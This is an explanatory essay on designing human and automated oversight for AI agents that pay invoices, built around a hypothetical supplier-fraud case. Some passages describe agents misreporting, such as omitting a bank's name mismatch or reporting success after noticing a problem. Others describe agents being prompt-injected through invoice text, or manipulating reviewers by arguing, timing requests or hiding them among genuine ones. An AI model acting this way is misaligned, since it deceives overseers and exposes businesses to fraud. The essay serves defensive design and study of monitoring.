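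The designer also has to define what counts as risky. *Magentic-UI* (2025) uses an AI model to decide which actions need approval, with instructions to include anything irreversible, potentially harmful or "impactful", and to ask when unsure. These criteria are sensible, but a cautious model could flag half of an agent's work. Dan's company can avoid this by starting with the actions that could cost it the most money.

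### What Dan sees

A typical prompt might read "Pay Aldwick Timber £18,400? Bank details updated", with buttons for "approve" and "deny". A better one would be:

"This £18,400 would go to an account you have never paid. The bank says the account isn't in Aldwick's name. The new account number came from an email on Tuesday, and nobody has confirmed it by phone."

The buttons below would let Dan cancel, ask a colleague, or hold the payment while someone phones Aldwick. Company policy requires a phone call when details change, so "pay now" would appear only after someone had recorded the result of the call. For less serious actions, the prompt should show "approve" and the exit options equally clearly.

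Exit options have the best experimental support of any design choice in a bank's warning screen, though the evidence comes from a simulated app. It is unknown whether they work as well with AI agents, because participants in the studies by Hossain and colleagues and by Yan could only allow or refuse an action. The agent should also set a postponed payment aside and carry on with the other 30 invoices, because Dan would have a reason to approve the payment if holding it stopped that work.

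Another approach is to ask Dan which account the company should pay before he sees the agent's answer. The screen could first show him the invoice and the supplier's payment history. Psychologists call this a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that makes someone think where they might otherwise follow a habit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment with 199 participants in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such steps can reduce overreliance on AI. It also warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text to get past the question.

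The banking evidence gives little support for asking extra questions. In the simulated app, targeting that included them had little effect without exit options. Dan's company might ask them only for large payments and check whether his answers are ever useful.

Even the better prompt could fail. The criminal's email may say that Aldwick's new account is in its parent company's name, which would explain the mismatch. If Dan believes the email, he may see the bank's result as confirmation of it.

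### A hold with a task and an owner

Dan holds the payment. The system assigns Dan's colleague Meera to phone Aldwick and confirm the details by noon on Thursday. If she doesn't, the system cancels the payment.

The hold keeps the £18,400 in the company's account, but it is unlikely to expose the fraud by itself, because Aldwick won't ask about its money until the invoice is overdue. If the system cancels the payment by default at the deadline, a staff shortage can't let it through, as one did in the Brazilian simulation, but the company risks paying an honest supplier late.

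The banking evidence for delays is weak, since no published trial compares a wait that includes a task with one that doesn't. Neither Hossain and colleagues nor Yan tested holds on AI actions. A designer has more freedom with an agent than a bank has with a payment, because the designer can make many of the agent's actions reversible. Priya's agent could archive the 14 old branches for a week instead of deleting them, and ask whoever last worked on each one whether they still need it. A colleague who objected would get her work back, so Priya might not need a prompt.

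### The number already on file

Meera calls the phone number in the company's records from before Tuesday. She asks Aldwick's bookkeeper for the account number for payments, without first telling him the one in the email. He gives the old number and says Aldwick hasn't changed banks. Meera cancels the payment and warns him that someone may be using Aldwick's email.

The call works because the criminal controls the email but not the phone. It would fail if the agent had already replaced the phone number on file with one from the email's signature, so the agent shouldn't be able to edit that number or make the call itself. It would also fail if a dishonest employee at Aldwick answered and confirmed the false account.

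Meera is better placed than Dan to make the call, because he needs the timber by Monday and has spent the morning working with the agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goals while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe. Meera has only one question to answer. She should start from the invoice, the payment history and the bank's result, because a summary from Dan or the agent could pass on the same mistake.

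The banking evidence for involving a second person comes mainly from individual cases, such as Mr C's conversation with his wife. A benefit is plausible, but no trial has measured it, and the experiments with AI agents each used one reviewer at a time.

The company also has to decide who may refuse. It could let either Dan or Meera stop a payment to a changed account but require both to approve one. This decision is simpler than it was for Barclays in the Philipp case, because the company owns the money and gave the agent its authority. It can set these rules before anyone is under pressure. But if Aldwick really has changed banks, a needless refusal could delay the timber, so the owner should be able to settle a disagreement the same day. The banking evidence on who may refuse comes from law and practice. Singapore's few restriction orders, for example, don't show how often refusals are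 right.

### Spending limits and signed mandates

So far, Dan has been at his desk to answer the prompt, but new payment systems also let agents buy things when nobody is there. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), for example, records the user's permission in a *mandate*, a digitally signed document that can't be altered without detection.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate shows the seller what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies what it may pay. If the user is present, she sees and approves the final purchase on a screen that no language model controls. If she won't be present, she signs "open" mandates that set limits. The agent later chooses the goods and signs a "closed" mandate for that specific purchase. The seller and payment companies then check that the purchase falls within her limits.

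The limits can include a budget and which cards or accounts the agent may use. Eco, a payments company, also lists allowed payees, a range of amounts, dates and rules for repeat purchases. A mandate to pay suppliers' invoices of up to £20,000 would let Dan's £18,400 payment through, while one that allowed payments only to Aldwick's existing account would block it. An emailed invoice might never go through AP2, which expects the seller to sign the details of the sale, but the choice of limits also matters in accounting software.

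A signature proves that someone approved certain terms, but not that the terms were what they wanted. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can manipulate what an AI agent reads before it signs, without tampering with the signatures. European payment rules have a similar limit. They require the code that approves a payment to be tied to the amount and payee the customer sees, which stops a criminal from switching the account afterwards but doesn't help if the account was wrong from the start.

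### A name check with nobody watching

If an agent submits the payment at 3 a.m., the bank's warning about a name mismatch may reach only the agent. The agent could then accept the email's explanation and continue, or leave the mismatch out of its morning report. AP2 requires companies to check signatures, limits and whether the mandate belongs to this purchase, but it doesn't list comparing the payee's name with the name on the account among their duties.

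Software could handle mismatches better than people, who get tired of seeing them. Dan's company could program its payment system to hold any payment without a full match and notify a person, whatever the agent concludes. Most mismatches are innocent, so applying the rule to every payment would be a nuisance. If the rule covered only new and changed accounts, it might affect a few payments a month.

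The bank also needs to know what the customer allowed. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Without that information, it can't tell whether the agent bought the wrong thing or the customer changed her mind. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that a review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority calls for consumers to be able to give agents limited authority, which the consumers can withdraw and others can verify.

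### Who bears the loss

It's unclear who would have had to cover the loss if the £18,400 had gone to the criminal. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* considers a similar case, in which hidden text in an invoice makes an agent use a criminal's bank details. British law offers two ways to get the money back, but neither fits this kind of case well.

The first covers unauthorised payments. A customer can consent to payments in advance, so the bank could argue that Dan's company authorised this one when it gave the agent the job. The company could reply that it had agreed to pay suppliers at their real accounts, not to follow a criminal's instructions. The rules don't settle which is right.

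The second is the reimbursement requirement for APP scams, which covers very small businesses such as Dan's as well as consumers. But it defines a scam as a criminal deceiving "a consumer", and doesn't address cases where the criminal deceives only software. If Dan had read the email, believed it and approved the payment, the case would be much closer to an ordinary APP scam. His approval might therefore help the company get a refund even though it did nothing to prevent the fraud.

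In a July 2026 consultation on payment services, the UK government asked whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability need updating for payments made by AI agents. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA expects firms to consider whether to accept such payments and what liabilities would follow. Regulated firms remain responsible for complying with the rules even if another company built their AI.

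American customers face a similar uncertainty. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), an agent can't be held responsible for its mistakes under US law, so a person or a company must bear the loss. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether major banks are unfairly passing these losses to customers who let agents use their accounts. A bank that can always pass on the loss has little financial reason to improve its checks.

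AP2's mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but the protocol doesn't determine who pays. The evidence might not help Dan if his company had signed a broad mandate for invoices up to £20,000, because the records would show that the agent had stayed within it.

### Testing reviewers with planted cases

The company can't tell from Dan's approvals whether he would notice a false invoice, because false invoices are too rare. It can find out by planting harmless tests among his ordinary prompts. A test might show a payment whose destination has been changed to an account the company controls, and the system would block the payment whatever Dan chose.

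Suppose that over several months the company plants 50 cases and its reviewers catch 35, or 70%. With only 50 cases, luck could have moved that figure a lot, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 56% to 81%. The company can be fairly confident that its reviewers catch more than half of such cases, but not that they catch as many as three-quarters.

The company can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real frauds the reviewers miss. If they caught 7 real frauds in the same period, and real frauds are as hard to spot as the planted ones, there were probably about 10 in total and 3 got through. If the company plants only crude fakes, it will overestimate the catch rate and underestimate the number missed.

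Comparing two prompts takes many more cases. A test would need about 290 planted cases per version to have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 80%. A six-person firm would never reach that number, but a company that makes AI agents could reach it across its users. The company should randomly assign people to each version and allow for the possibility that one careless reviewer accounts for many of the misses.

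The company should also record refusals of harmless actions, since someone who refuses everything would catch all 50. It should keep the planted cases rare and spread them out, because a cluster of tests could make reviewers more alert than usual, as visible failures seemed to do in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues. Hossain and colleagues, who used harmful requests half the time in their experiment, recommend varying that share in future studies.

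Reviewers should know that tests happen, but not when. If the company punishes reviewers who fail a test, they may start refusing anything unfamiliar, and honest suppliers will be paid late.

### Should software do the reviewing?

AI monitors can already recognise some dangerous actions better than people, as Anthropic's automated checker did. Hossain and colleagues also tested a monitor that tracked where each file's contents came from and blocked actions that broke the user's instructions or that it couldn't assess. With one agent, it cut attacks that caused harm from 52 in 120 to 6, while the agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks instead of 104. Someone clicking through hundreds of prompts is unlikely to do as well.

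But when harmful actions are rare, most alerts can be false alarms, whether they come from an AI monitor or a bank's fraud software. In a separate test of 240 actions, half of them harmful, the monitor flagged 89% of the harmful actions and about 4% of the harmless ones. At those rates, if only 20 in 10,000 actions were harmful, the monitor would raise about 434 alerts, of which about 18 would be for harmful actions.

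Sending every alert to a person would reduce the false alarms but could undo much of the protection. If the monitor flags 89% of harmful actions and the reviewer refuses 70% of those, together they stop only 62%. Yan's participants approved nearly half of the unrequested actions that an AI reviewer had flagged. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the monitor block clear violations and sending people the cases it can't decide, with a note of what evidence is missing. People would then spend their time on questions they may be able to answer.

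Asking the agent to check itself is less promising. In tests of agents that operate a computer, *SEAM* (2026) found that agents given time to reason recommended stopping in 90–97% of harmful tasks when asked, but asking reduced subsequent harmful actions by only about 12 percentage points. Some agents noted a problem while reasoning, carried on and then reported success without mentioning it.

Monitors should therefore replace most routine prompts, provided that they are separate from the agent and someone measures what they miss. They can't replace Meera's call so easily, because a monitor can detect that the account number has changed, but nothing on the company's computers shows whether Aldwick really changed banks. Another AI system could phone Aldwick, as long as the purchasing agent couldn't influence the call. Who makes the call matters less than getting the answer from a source the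 criminal doesn't control.

### Prompts that people switch off

Even a well-designed prompt does nothing once the user has turned it off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, prompts didn't make the action's effect clear. The reports don't include users who turned prompts off and had no trouble, so they can't show how much turning prompts off increases the risk. But they suggest that asking more often can reduce oversight, because some users would rather accept the risk than answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

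This objection is a good reason to remove most prompts, but not the last few. If Aldwick and the company's other suppliers change their bank details ten times a year in total, confirming each change with a £15 call costs £150 a year. The company could let Dan turn off prompts for small payments to known accounts, but allow only the owner to change the rule about new bank details. It could also delay any change to that rule until the next day, so that nobody could switch off the protection in the middle of a scam.

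### An agent that argues its case

An agent under a criminal's control could coach Dan much as the caller coached Mr C. It could tell him that the name check often fails for new business accounts, remind him that the timber is due on Monday and answer each of his doubts. A capable language model could do this politely at any hour, with far more information about the company than most scammers have.

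Better wording alone is unlikely to protect Dan, so the company should also limit the agent's part in his decision. The approval screen can show the records without the agent's explanation, and Dan can decide without chatting to the agent. Meera's call would be even harder for the agent to influence, because she doesn't use it and starts from a phone number it can't change.

An AI agent that needs human approval would still choose which actions to propose and when. It could request approval for a harmful payment at five on a Friday, or hide the request among forty genuine ones. A fixed rule that flags changed bank details would catch the payment at any hour, but no rule can list every harmful action in advance.

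We don't know how well reviewers would resist this kind of pressure. Neither Hossain and colleagues nor Yan let the agent respond to a reviewer's doubts, just as the simulated banking app left out the scammer. A planted case could test this by having the agent argue for a harmful action while the system prevents the action from happening.
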